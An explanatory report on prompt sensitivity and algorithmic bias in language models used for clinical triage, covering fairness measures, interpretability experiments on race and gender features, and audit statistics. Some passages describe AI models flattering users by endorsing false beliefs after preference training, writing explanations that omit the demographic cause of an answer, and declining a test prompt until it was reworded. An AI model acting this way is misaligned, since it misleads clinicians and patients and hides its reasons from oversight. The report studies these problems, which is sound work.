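# Prompt sensitivity and algorithmic bias in large language models used for clinical reasoning

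## How language models are used in clinical reasoning, and what sensitivity and bias mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. The model then takes a text, called the prompt, and extends it word by word. The text it adds is called the output. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including standing instructions from the company or hospital that runs it, the patient's case, and any earlier conversation, so a doctor who types a single line may be sending several pages, most of which she never sees.

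Clinicians and patients use these models for four main tasks: deciding how urgently someone needs care (triage), working out what is wrong (diagnosis), choosing drugs, doses and procedures (treatment choice), and estimating the probability of a future event, such as a return to hospital within a month (risk estimation). Researchers study triage a lot, probably in part because its answer is a single number on a short scale, which is much easier to compare across prompts than a page of treatment advice.

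### Who uses the models, and for what

Patients can now share their medical records with a chatbot when they ask it about their health. OpenAI opened a health service to US users of ChatGPT on 23 July 2026, and they can connect Apple Health and supported medical records to it, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026). *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures from January, before the launch, according to which more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health and seven in ten health conversations took place outside clinic hours. Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity have announced similar products.

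On OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, doctors ask about treatment more than diagnosis. The medical journal JAMA published a study of the service's logs in October 2026. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of that study, reports that more than 950,000 US clinicians asked 271 million questions in two and a half years, 33.1% about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not check whether the answers were right.

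Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's Darwin model answered every question correctly on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. This result is weak evidence about sensitivity, because such an exam presents each question in only one wording and about one patient. A model could answer them all correctly and still get a case wrong when a nurse phrases it differently.

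OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) describes agents that carry out work across a hospital's existing software. Other institutions run a model on their own machines to protect privacy and reduce cost. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) mentions a pilot in which 22 radiologists and residents used a locally run model.

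### The Emergency Severity Index

Several of the experiments in later sections ask a model to assign a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level triage scale. About 94% of US emergency departments use it, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). A nurse works through four questions in order:

1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now? If so, level 1.
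2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
3. How many types of resource will the patient need before the department can admit, discharge or transfer them? Many means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
4. Are the vital signs dangerous? For an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level.

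| Level | Typical patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiac arrest; anaphylaxis |
| 2 | Chest pain that may be a heart attack, in a patient who is stable for now; fever during chemotherapy |
| 3 | Stable, but needs blood tests and a chest X-ray |
| 4 | A cut that needs stitches and nothing else |
| 5 | A prescription refill |

In the third question, resources are counted by type, so three different blood tests count as one resource, and a blood test plus an X-ray count as two. Crutches and oral medicines do not count.

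Lower numbers mean greater urgency, so under-triage (assigning a patient a lower urgency than the case requires) results in a number that is too high. The distinction between levels 2 and 3 matters most for safety, because a level-2 patient may deteriorate while a level-3 patient can, in principle, wait.

The scale has rules, but applying them still takes judgement. The Emergency Nurses Association puts nurses' accuracy at 59% overall and about 43% on the second question. Researchers who score a model against the levels that nurses assigned to real patients are therefore using a rather unreliable standard.

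### Sensitivity and bias in one case

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output caused by a change in the prompt that leaves the clinical facts the same. Algorithmic bias, which overlaps with prompt sensitivity, is a systematic difference between patient groups in a system's output or accuracy that the patients' clinical needs do not justify.

A hospital might test a model with a vignette, a short written case, about a 54-year-old with two hours of chest pressure, nausea and a pulse of 96. This case is level 2 on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The hospital writes two versions that differ only in the word "man" or "woman" (a counterfactual pair) and runs each 100 times, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

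Suppose model A wrongly assigns level 3 in 5 of 100 runs when the note uses full sentences, and in 20 of 100 when it uses a nurse's abbreviations. The figures are the same for the man and the woman. Model A is sensitive to the prompt, and the extra errors affect any patient whose nurse abbreviates to save time.

Model B handles abbreviations well, but it under-triages the man in 5 runs and the woman in 35. This shows both sensitivity and bias, because changing one word changed the model's answers in a way that disadvantaged one group. Averaged over both patients, model B is wrong in 20% of runs, the same rate as model A on abbreviated notes, so a hospital that checked only overall accuracy could not tell the two models apart.

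Model C gives the same answer whichever word the note contains, so it is not sensitive to the stated sex. However, it recognises a heart attack only when the patient reports chest pressure, and some patients have fatigue, nausea or weakness instead. The Emergency Nurses Association warns triage nurses about these presentations and tells them to pay close attention to female patients. If more women than men arrive with such symptoms, model C under-triages more women, and swapping the word will not reveal this bias.

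The categories can also overlap. If some patients, such as those in crowded public hospitals, had abbreviated notes more often than others, model A's seemingly neutral flaw would also become a bias.

"Systematic difference" has several formal definitions, and *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a test of sex bias in model triage, lists the main ones. Demographic parity requires a model to flag equal shares of each group. Equalized odds requires equal rates of true and false alarms across groups. Calibration requires a given risk score to correspond to the same actual risk in each group. Counterfactual fairness, the idea behind the swapped word, requires that a person would receive the same decision if they belonged to another group.

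A model generally cannot catch the same share of ill patients, have the same share of correct alarms, and have the same false-alarm rate in every group. Suppose 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women have a serious illness. A model catches 80% of the ill patients in each group, and 80% of its alarms in each group are correct. It raises 400 alarms for men, 80 of them false, and 200 for women, 40 of them false. Because there are 600 healthy men and 800 healthy women, the false-alarm rate is 13% for men and 5% for women. Engineering cannot remove that gap while the other two figures stay equal and the illness stays more common in men. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters for the task, and auditors who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

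### Details that should change the answer

Some facts about a patient's identity are clinically relevant. Lower abdominal pain on one side raises the possibility of an ectopic pregnancy or a twisted ovary in a patient who has ovaries, so a model that ignored sex in that case would be dangerous. A pregnant or recently pregnant patient with a systolic blood pressure above 150 is level 2 under the ESI even with no other symptoms. Chest pain is more likely to mean coronary disease at 64 than at 24, and a fever above 38°C puts a baby in its first four weeks at level 2 or higher, while an older child with the same temperature may be able to wait.

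Researchers who swap a patient's sex to test for bias have to remove sex-linked cases first. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews excluded obstetric presentations altogether and left another 22 sex-linked cases out of the paired comparison.

Other details should not change the model's answer. A broken thigh bone hurts whatever the patient's race, and a surname or a spelling mistake doesn't affect how soon someone with crushing chest pain needs an electrocardiogram.

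The cases between these are disputed, and much of the dispute depends on which task the model is doing. For example, a discharge plan that relies on refrigerated insulin or a week of bed rest will fail for a homeless patient who has no refrigerator or bed. A model that rewrites the plan on learning that he is homeless may be responding correctly. But homelessness is no reason to make him wait longer to be seen for chest pain, and one triage audit that Young and Matthews summarise in their pain study found that homelessness led to harmful changes in priority.

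It is harder to judge whether a model should take insurance status into account. Suggesting a cheaper drug to an uninsured patient might spare her a prescription she can't afford to fill, or it might give her worse care based on a guess about her finances. Insurance status is also a proxy, meaning a detail that is correlated with membership of a group but is not itself an identity label. A model that responds to it may therefore treat racial groups differently even when race is never mentioned.

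Race falls partly in this middle because average risks differ. The Emergency Nurses Association gives a US maternal death rate of 23.8 per 100,000 live births overall and 55.3 among Black women. One could argue that a triage system should therefore react faster to a Black woman's headache in pregnancy, or that race is a crude guide to any individual's risk and a model that learns to use it will use it in the wrong places. Under the ESI, this choice is unnecessary because any pregnant patient with a headache goes to level 2. Relying on a direct clinical sign seems like the better solution, but there isn't always one.

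### Unequal care before language models

Human clinicians are a poor baseline for judging bias in language models, because their assessment and treatment of pain differ by patients' race. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an emergency-room study in which 57% of Black patients with a broken limb received painkillers, compared with 74% of white patients, although the two groups reported similar pain. It also cites a study in which physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients.

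The evidence on sex is less consistent. Young and Matthews describe an emergency department where 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid despite similar pain scores. In a vignette study of back pain, female patients got higher ratings for antidepressants and mental-health referral, but only from female clinicians. The ESI triage handbook cites studies of under-triage among minority patients and older people, and acknowledges that some practice cases in its previous edition reinforced bias.

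Hoffman and colleagues investigated the causes of the gap in pain treatment. They recruited 222 white medical students and residents, who read two mock cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10, recommended treatment, and judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people. Eleven of the statements were false, including that Black people have thicker skin and that their blood coagulates more quickly.

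About half of the trainees rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. People often overstate this figure by treating all of these trainees as firm believers, but "possibly true" was enough to count, and the average trainee endorsed only about 12% of the false items. More importantly, trainees who endorsed more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations for the Black patient. Those who endorsed few rated the Black patient's pain higher, by almost the same margin, and showed no bias in treatment. These opposite errors cancelled out, so the trainees as a whole showed no racial gap in pain ratings. The same thing can happen when researchers pool the answers of several language models.

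The well-known Hoffman study has had one recorded replication attempt, which failed, according to FORRT's *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, an entry in an atlas of replications. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports that attempt, part of a project that reran one result per paper with online participants. The project's supplementary notes class the Hoffman result as a comparison between separate groups of people. That fits the paper's first experiment, in which 92 members of the public each rated either a Black or a white person's pain, but not the trainee experiment, in which everybody rated both. The finding about the public is therefore doubtful, while the finding about trainees has not been retested. The evidence for unequal treatment itself comes from other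 studies, of real patients.

Software also produced unequal care before language models were used for triage. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program of a kind that US health systems applied to millions of people to decide who should get extra help with complex illness. The program predicted each patient's future health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients have worse access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

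Audits of language models have found comparable disparities in some settings and none in others. The cost algorithm's fault lay in the quantity its designers chose to predict. An audit that changes the patient's stated race and looks for a different answer can miss that kind of fault, just as it can miss model C's blind spot.

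## Why a detail in the prompt changes the answer

Swapping one word in a case can change a language model's answer because the model puts all the text through the same calculation, which produces only probabilities for the next piece of text. The patient's age, her oxygen saturation, a spelling mistake and her brother's opinion all enter that calculation.

### From prompt to probability

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer changes a token's numbers according to the tokens before it. By the later layers, the numbers at the word "pressure" can carry information about where the pressure is, how long it has lasted and who has it. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations.

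At the end of the prompt, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with four possible continuations of "So long and thanks for", where logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next one.

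Temperature controls how much randomness enters each pick. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between logits. In the textbook's example, the leading word's probability rises from 44% to 59% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 95% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score.

A hospital's standing instructions, a nurse's note and the patient's own words all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". He is writing about attackers who hide commands in documents, but the same design means that nothing marks a blood result as evidence and a surname as only a label. Training often teaches a model to give the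 surname almost no weight, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

### A worked example in log-odds

Suppose a triage prompt ends by asking whether the patient needs emergency care, and the next word will almost certainly be "yes" or "no". The effect of a detail is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of "yes" to the chance of "no". A 50% chance of "yes" is a log-odds of 0, higher chances are positive, and lower ones are negative. Under softmax, the log-odds equal the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

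Suppose, for illustration, that adding "uninsured" to the note lowers that difference by 0.8. The odds of "yes" fall to about 45% of what they were, and the chance of "yes" falls by an amount that depends on how clear the case was.

| Chance of "yes" before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Chance of "yes" after | Answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.48 | 2.68 | 94% | "Yes" both times |
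| 80% | 1.39 | 0.59 | 64% | "Yes" both times |
| 65% | 0.62 | −0.18 | 45% | Changes to "no" |
| 50% | 0 | −0.80 | 31% | A tie, then "no" |
| 20% | −1.39 | −2.19 | 10% | "No" both times |

The probability of a "yes" falls by 19 percentage points in the borderline case and by about 3 in the clearest one. Tests that add reassuring remarks to the prompt, covered in a later section, also show larger effects in borderline cases. Even in the clearest case, though, the chance of a wrong "no" roughly doubles, from 3% to 6%, which means more than 30 extra mistakes per thousand such patients.

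At temperature 0, the answer depends only on the sign of the log-odds. The push therefore changes the answer only if the probability of "yes" started between 50% and about 69% (a log-odds of 0.8). In that range, the model answers "yes" on every run before the push and "no" on every run after it. An auditor would see no effect outside that range, even though the log-odds had moved just as far. Temperatures between 0 and 1 produce intermediate results. At 0.5 the push counts double, so a 50% probability of "yes" drops to 17%, compared with 31% at temperature 1.

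Real models are more complicated than the table shows. The size of the push varies with the rest of the prompt, because the layers combine words, so "uninsured" may matter more beside "wants a refill" than beside "crushing chest pain". Most answers also run to many tokens, and each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. If the model is almost equally likely to mention anxiety or the heart in its first sentence, a small push can decide which, even at temperature 0, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice.

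### Associations in training text

Training a model to predict the next word strengthens any pattern that improves its predictions, whether or not the pattern has a medical cause. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" learns to associate professors with male pronouns.

Hospital notes can have the same effect. *Hurtful Words* (2020) is an early demonstration using BERT, an older and much smaller kind of model that fills in missing words rather than continuing a text. It compares a version trained on scientific writing with the same model after further training on clinical notes. In fill-in sentences drawn from eight categories of note, the first version slightly favoured female pronouns, and the gender difference was significant in only two categories. After training on the notes, the difference was significant in seven, and the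 model predicted male pronouns almost exclusively. Most of the conditions in the test appeared more often in men's discharge summaries. Since only the second version was trained on the notes, this is fairly direct evidence that clinical text changes a model's probabilities.

Wording can also bias a model's answer without any mention of the patient's identity. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023) describes a hypothetical model that predicts violence from patients' notes. If staff use hostile language more readily about Black patients, and such language is the best predictor of violence, the model may overpredict violence for Black patients. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it needs no unusual assumptions.

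However, models can exaggerate real-world proportions. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to invent patients with particular diseases. With sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% of the invented patients were female, compared with about 64% of real US patients. With hepatitis B, 74% were Asian, compared with about 21%. A low sampling temperature exaggerates any majority, but the temperature they used, 0.7, would raise 64% to only 69%. The rest of the exaggeration must come from the model's own probabilities.

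It is unclear how much of that comes from the training text. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) proposes measuring how strongly common training collections associate diseases with race and gender, then comparing the result with GPT-4's output and with actual US prevalence. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) made a similar comparison for a 2019 model trained on notes from a Boston hospital. Soetan put descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from the notes and recorded how the model's probabilities for words like "refused" changed. Of 32 significant changes, 21 were in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in Black patients' notes as in white patients', but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man.

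Soetan concludes that the model mostly generated these biases itself instead of inheriting them, which seems too strong. Soetan sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, but the model learned from the text of the notes, which seldom mentions race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found race mentioned in only 4.3% of the discharge summaries they used from the same hospital database. A model can't learn to associate "refused" with the word "Black" from notes that don't contain the word "Black". Soetan also reports 32 significant findings in one place and 17 in another, so the 21-to-11 split deserves little weight. The result does show that nobody can identify a model's associations by counting words in its training text.

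### Training on human approval

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it in two more stages. They first train it on instructions paired with good responses. Then they show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and train the model towards the preferred kind. Many developers do this with a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like a response. If people tend to like responses that agree with them, this training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

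In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the probabilities of a model's responses. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. In the idealised case, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher-reward responses, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

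Rewarding agreement during training also shifts log-odds. If every response that agrees with the user earns 0.4 more reward than every response that corrects them, and β is 2, training adds 0.8 to the log-odds of agreeing. The change in probability contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the chance of agreement before training. That factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.03 when p is 3%, so a model that already corrects nearly everyone on some point will barely change unless the difference in reward is very large.

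Shapira and colleagues then tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with the user. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an unfounded doubt, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with the models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The correcting responses scored higher on most questions, so it is too simple to say that approval training makes models agree.

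The reward model's scores predicted behaviour. The researchers had a model write several responses and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing from more responses increased agreement with the user where agreement scored higher, and reduced it where correction scored higher. Across all the questions, a model also agreed with wrong users more often after preference training than before it. The experiment used general-knowledge questions and didn't test whether the same thing happens when a patient writes that his chest pain is probably indigestion, though that is a natural inference.

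### Replacing the activations for gender and race

The methods so far compare what goes into a model with what comes out. Activation patching changes the calculation in the middle. Ahsan and colleagues used it on OLMo-7B-Instruct to find where the model represents a patient's gender:

1. They ran the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the activations at "Male" in one layer.
2. They ran a second prompt, which asked for a description of a patient with multiple sclerosis, and overwrote the activations at one token with the saved ones.
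3. They measured how much this raised the probability that the model would describe a man, and repeated the procedure for other layers and tokens.

Information about the patient's gender was concentrated at the last token of the disease's name in layer 18, near the middle of the model. Overwriting the activations there at their original strength had little effect. At twice the strength, the model made every patient it invented with multiple sclerosis or sarcoidosis male, and the text stayed fluent.

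Activations saved from the word "prostate", in a prompt about prostate cancer, also worked, although the word doesn't name a gender. They changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences unrelated to medicine, such as one about why a nurse lost her job. A disease name can evidently convey gender to the model even when the prompt never mentions it.

Information about race was spread across more layers than information about gender. Changes in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20 all had some effect, but no single layer had as much effect for race as layer 18 had for gender. Overwriting several neighbouring layers at once worked better than overwriting one.

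Ahsan and colleagues then tested the method on 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, asking the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the gender test, they removed the gendered words from the summaries. Across four phrasings of the question, the model answered yes an average of 3.5 percentage points more often with the "female" activations than with the "male" ones, and 8.25 points more often with "Black" than with "white". The gaps varied a lot between phrasings. Stating the identity in words instead produced gaps of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women and, according to one source the researchers cite, in Black adults, so some of the difference may reflect real base rates.

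In a test of diagnosis, the average rank of the correct disease differed by 0.24 places between male and female patients and by 0.08 places between Black and white patients. Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers used only one case for each comparison and generated 500 lists of diagnoses for it. The results show that a patient's sex or race can affect the ranking, but they provide little evidence of how often this matters.

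### Sparse autoencoders and the "Black" feature

Patching requires researchers to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to sort a model's activations into thousands of separate features, only a few of which should be active at any token. Researchers then describe each feature based on the text that activates it, but these descriptions are guesses. In Google's Gemma 2 model, Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was often active on heart-valve replacements.

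The researchers used two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Both are small by current standards. To find features related to race, they ran discharge summaries through each model and trained a simple classifier to predict from the features whether the patient was Black or white. The most informative feature was active on "African American", but also on cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

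A feature can be active on a word without influencing the answer, so Ahsan and Wallace tested for influence by steering. They raised the activation of the "Black" feature while two models processed 500 hospital summaries, and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising the equivalent "white" feature lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

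The researchers chose the strength of the steering partly by how many "yes" answers it produced in a trial set. The experiment therefore shows that this feature can influence the models' judgements about violence, but it doesn't measure how much the words "African American" in an ordinary note would change the answer.

Their next experiment is closer to ordinary use. They wrote the patient's race into real summaries and pain cases, then measured the difference in the log-odds of "yes" between the Black and white versions.

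| Question | Model | Average shift for the Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of cocaine abuse? | 2 billion | +0.15 |
| Risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy? | 2 billion | +0.18 |
| Risk of uterine fibroids? | 9 billion | +0.51 |
| Give pain medication? | 2 billion | +0.17 |
| Give pain medication? | 9 billion | −0.20 |

All five shifts were statistically significant, and all were smaller than the invented 0.8 above. A shift of −0.20 lowers a 50% chance of pain medication to 45% and a 97% chance to about 96%. At temperature 0, it would change the answer only for cases that started between 50% and 55%. But shifts in single cases can be larger than the average. The two pain results are the most interesting because two sizes of the same model shifted in opposite directions on the same cases. Averaging the two results would hide both shifts, as averaging hid the trainees' opposite errors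 in the Hoffman study.

To test whether the "Black" feature caused these shifts, Ahsan and Wallace switched off all the race-related features they had found, seven in one model and nine in the other. The log-odds of "yes" changed by less than 3% on every task, and the gap between Black and white patients shrank slightly on two tasks and stayed the same on three. But in a simpler task, where the model invented patients who used cocaine, switching off the "Black" feature reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. The researchers suspect that in realistic notes race is dispersed and mixed up with clinical concepts. If so, researchers can change a model's answers by manipulating a feature even if that feature is not the main way a typed word affects the answer.

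### Clinical information at the moment of answering

The last few lines of a prompt can also change the answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that some models rated the same asthma case as less urgent when they had to reply with a single letter. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B). They used 60 triage cases, each with and without a block of multiple-choice options at the end. The options might change how the model represents the case, or only how it gets from the case to an answer.

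In each model, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to pick out three features that were active on medical text and rarely on other text. These features were most active within the patient description. At the last token before the answer letter, where the model computes the letter's probability, all three were inactive in all 60 cases in every model. In the two Gemma models, features that were most active on the multiple-choice block accounted for more than 91% of the direct effect on the letters' scores.

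"Inactive" here describes only three features that separate medical from non-medical text, and the model may carry clinical information in other ways. The researchers therefore trained a probe, a classifier that uses the model's activations, to tell emergencies from other cases. Within the case description, it ranked an emergency above a non-emergency at least 95% of the time. Just before the answer letter, it did so 87% of the time in the smaller Gemma, 84% in the larger and 53% in Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. The Gemma models therefore still held plenty of information about urgency just before answering, but the probe found almost none in Qwen.

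The probe did about equally badly at the same point when the model was about to write free text (88%, 80% and 49%), so the loss of urgency can't by itself explain why the two formats give different answers. The similarity within the case description is also partly automatic, because these models process text from left to right and the options come after the case, so they can't affect the activations before them. When the researchers altered the features they had linked to the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. They accept that their findings are correlations. The evidence fits the idea that the format interferes at the last step, but nobody has yet restored the right answers by changing that step.

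*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model detected 65 of 144 dangerous cases (45%), while a probe on its activations ranked dangerous cases above harmless ones 98% of the time. The researchers call this a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action, but the subtraction mixes two different measures. Also, a probe trained on the correct labels can show that the information is available without showing that the model uses it.

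None of the attempts to close the gap corrected most of the 79 missed cases. Steering with a sparse autoencoder corrected none. Activation patching corrected 6 but made 6 correct answers wrong. The best method, which pushed activations strongly towards those typical of detected cases, corrected 19 and made 4 correct answers wrong. The autoencoder may have failed partly because Basu and colleagues trained it on only about 63,000 tokens and it kept some 1,455 features active at a time, which isn't very sparse. Even so, the overall result is a reason not to assume that a feature that correlates with danger causes the model's decisions about danger.

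### Why written reasons can omit the cause

When a doctor asks a model to explain its answer, the model generates the explanation like all its text, one probable token at a time. It has no log of which words in the prompt changed which logits, and no step checks the explanation against the calculation that produced the answer. An explanation is more probable when it resembles the explanations in the training text. Doctors who rate a patient as less urgent because of her race presumably seldom write that down, so a model has few such explanations to learn from and many that cite stress or medication.

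When Ahsan and Wallace raised the "Black" feature in their steering experiment and the answer changed to "yes", the models' outputs included reasons for the answer. In one example, these were the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. The researchers searched the reasons for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none in any output, although race was what they had changed.

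They present this as a failure of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. But their prompt asked for the patient's race, then "yes" or "no", and then the reasoning. The reasoning came after the answer, so it couldn't have produced it. The experiment is good evidence that explanations written after an answer can leave out a cause of that answer, but weaker evidence about reasoning written before it.

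Reasoning written before the answer has at least some influence on it, because the model computes the answer from text that includes the reasoning. But the reasoning can still mislead readers. If the word "woman" makes a sentence about anxiety slightly more likely than one about the heart, the reasoning may discuss anxiety and lead to a matching answer, with a coherent clinical argument that never mentions sex. A clinician therefore can't conclude that a patient's identity had no effect just because the rationale doesn't mention it.

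### From small open models to the ones patients use

Researchers can do these experiments only on models whose internal numbers are public, so outsiders can't patch or steer the commercial models behind most health chatbots. The models above have between 2 billion and 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B and Gemma 2 were already old when Ahsan and her colleagues studied them. Ahsan and Wallace also found troubling associations in gpt-oss-20b, a somewhat larger open model from OpenAI.

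Some parts of this explanation are more likely than others to apply to those models. Any model of this type calculates the next token in the same way, and the same arithmetic makes borderline cases move most. The finding that gender is located in layer 18 applies to one model. Even the direction of an effect may differ between models, as it did for pain medication in the two Gemma 2 models.

Researchers have mostly inferred where these pushes come from. To show that a particular association in the training text causes a particular clinical bias, they would have to train two copies of a model on text that differs only in that association, which is very expensive for a modern chatbot. *Hurtful Words* makes a comparison close to this, but for a small model and for pronouns rather than treatment. For a model in clinical use, the mechanism explains why an irrelevant word can matter and which patients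 it is most likely to affect, but researchers have to run the model on pairs of cases to find out whether the word does matter and by how much.

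## How researchers measure the effect of one changed detail

To find out whether a word changes a model's answers, researchers write a case and a second version that differs only in that word. They run both versions repeatedly, compare the decisions, and test whether the differences favour one version. A mistake at any of these steps can create an apparent bias or hide a real one. Some of the disagreement between published audits comes from these steps rather than from the models.

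### Writing the case and changing one detail

In a good test case, the changed detail has no clinical relevance and the right decision isn't obvious. Models' decisions change most in borderline cases, so an audit made up of obvious ones, such as cardiac arrests and prescription refills, would find very little. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 16 invented cases, including a clear, an intermediate and a borderline case for each of four kinds of task: triage, test ordering, medication and documentation.

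Changing only one detail in a prompt is difficult. In an early version of their design, Bellibatlu and colleagues added the phrase "with limited English proficiency" to some patients' descriptions and nothing to the others, so the prompts differed in form as well as content. They fixed this by describing every patient's English as either "full" or "limited". They also added three control versions. One repeats the original description exactly, and another adds an irrelevant fact (eye colour). The third gives an invented nationality, because a model may react to a rare word regardless of its meaning.

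The controls proved useful in a pilot with four cases and six decisions per case. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original prompt character for character changed 5, so the 6 changes were weak evidence of bias. The pilot also had a flaw at the prescribing step. A model had declined one of the original prompts, so the researchers reissued it with a remark that the cases were invented. The two versions therefore differed in more than the patient's identity, and the researchers drew no conclusions from those comparisons.

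### The flip rate and the noise floor

The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs in which the model's decision differs:

flip rate = pairs with different decisions ÷ all pairs

The noise floor is the same measure for pairs of runs of an identical prompt. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p. Two independent runs disagree if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, and each of these has probability p(1 − p). So:

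noise floor = 2p(1 − p)

The floor is how often two runs of the same prompt disagree. If p is the probability that the model answers "yes", the floor is zero when the model always gives the same answer, 18% when p is 10%, and at most 50%, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Auditors don't know p, so they estimate the floor by running the prompt several times and comparing every pair of runs. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If three of the ten answers are "yes" and seven are "no", 3 × 7 = 21 pairs disagree, so the estimated floor is 47%.

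Measuring how often two runs differ is better than checking whether the answer ever changed, because more runs give the answer more chances to change. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model carry out hospital-record tasks five times each. In all 43 tasks where the model placed orders, the orders varied across the five runs, but two runs of the same task differed only 78% of the time. Only the 78% figure can fairly be compared with results from studies that used three or ten runs.

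Some models are too unstable to audit this way. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that repeated runs of one small medical model, MedGemma-4B-PT, agreed exactly in only 3.72% of cases. The researchers sensibly left the model out of their bias analysis, so whether it was biased remains unknown.

The order of the runs matters too. Companies can update a hosted model without notice, so an auditor who runs all the male versions of a case on Monday and all the female versions on Tuesday may mistake the effect of an update for an effect of the patient's sex. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running the versions in random order.

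### Why a real effect barely raises the flip rate

It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and treat the remainder as the size of the bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this doesn't work for a yes-or-no decision. Let the probability of "yes" be p for one version of a case and q for the other. One run of each version will give different decisions with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

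The average of the two versions' noise floors is

½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (q − p)². Therefore:

expected flip rate = average noise floor + (change in probability)²

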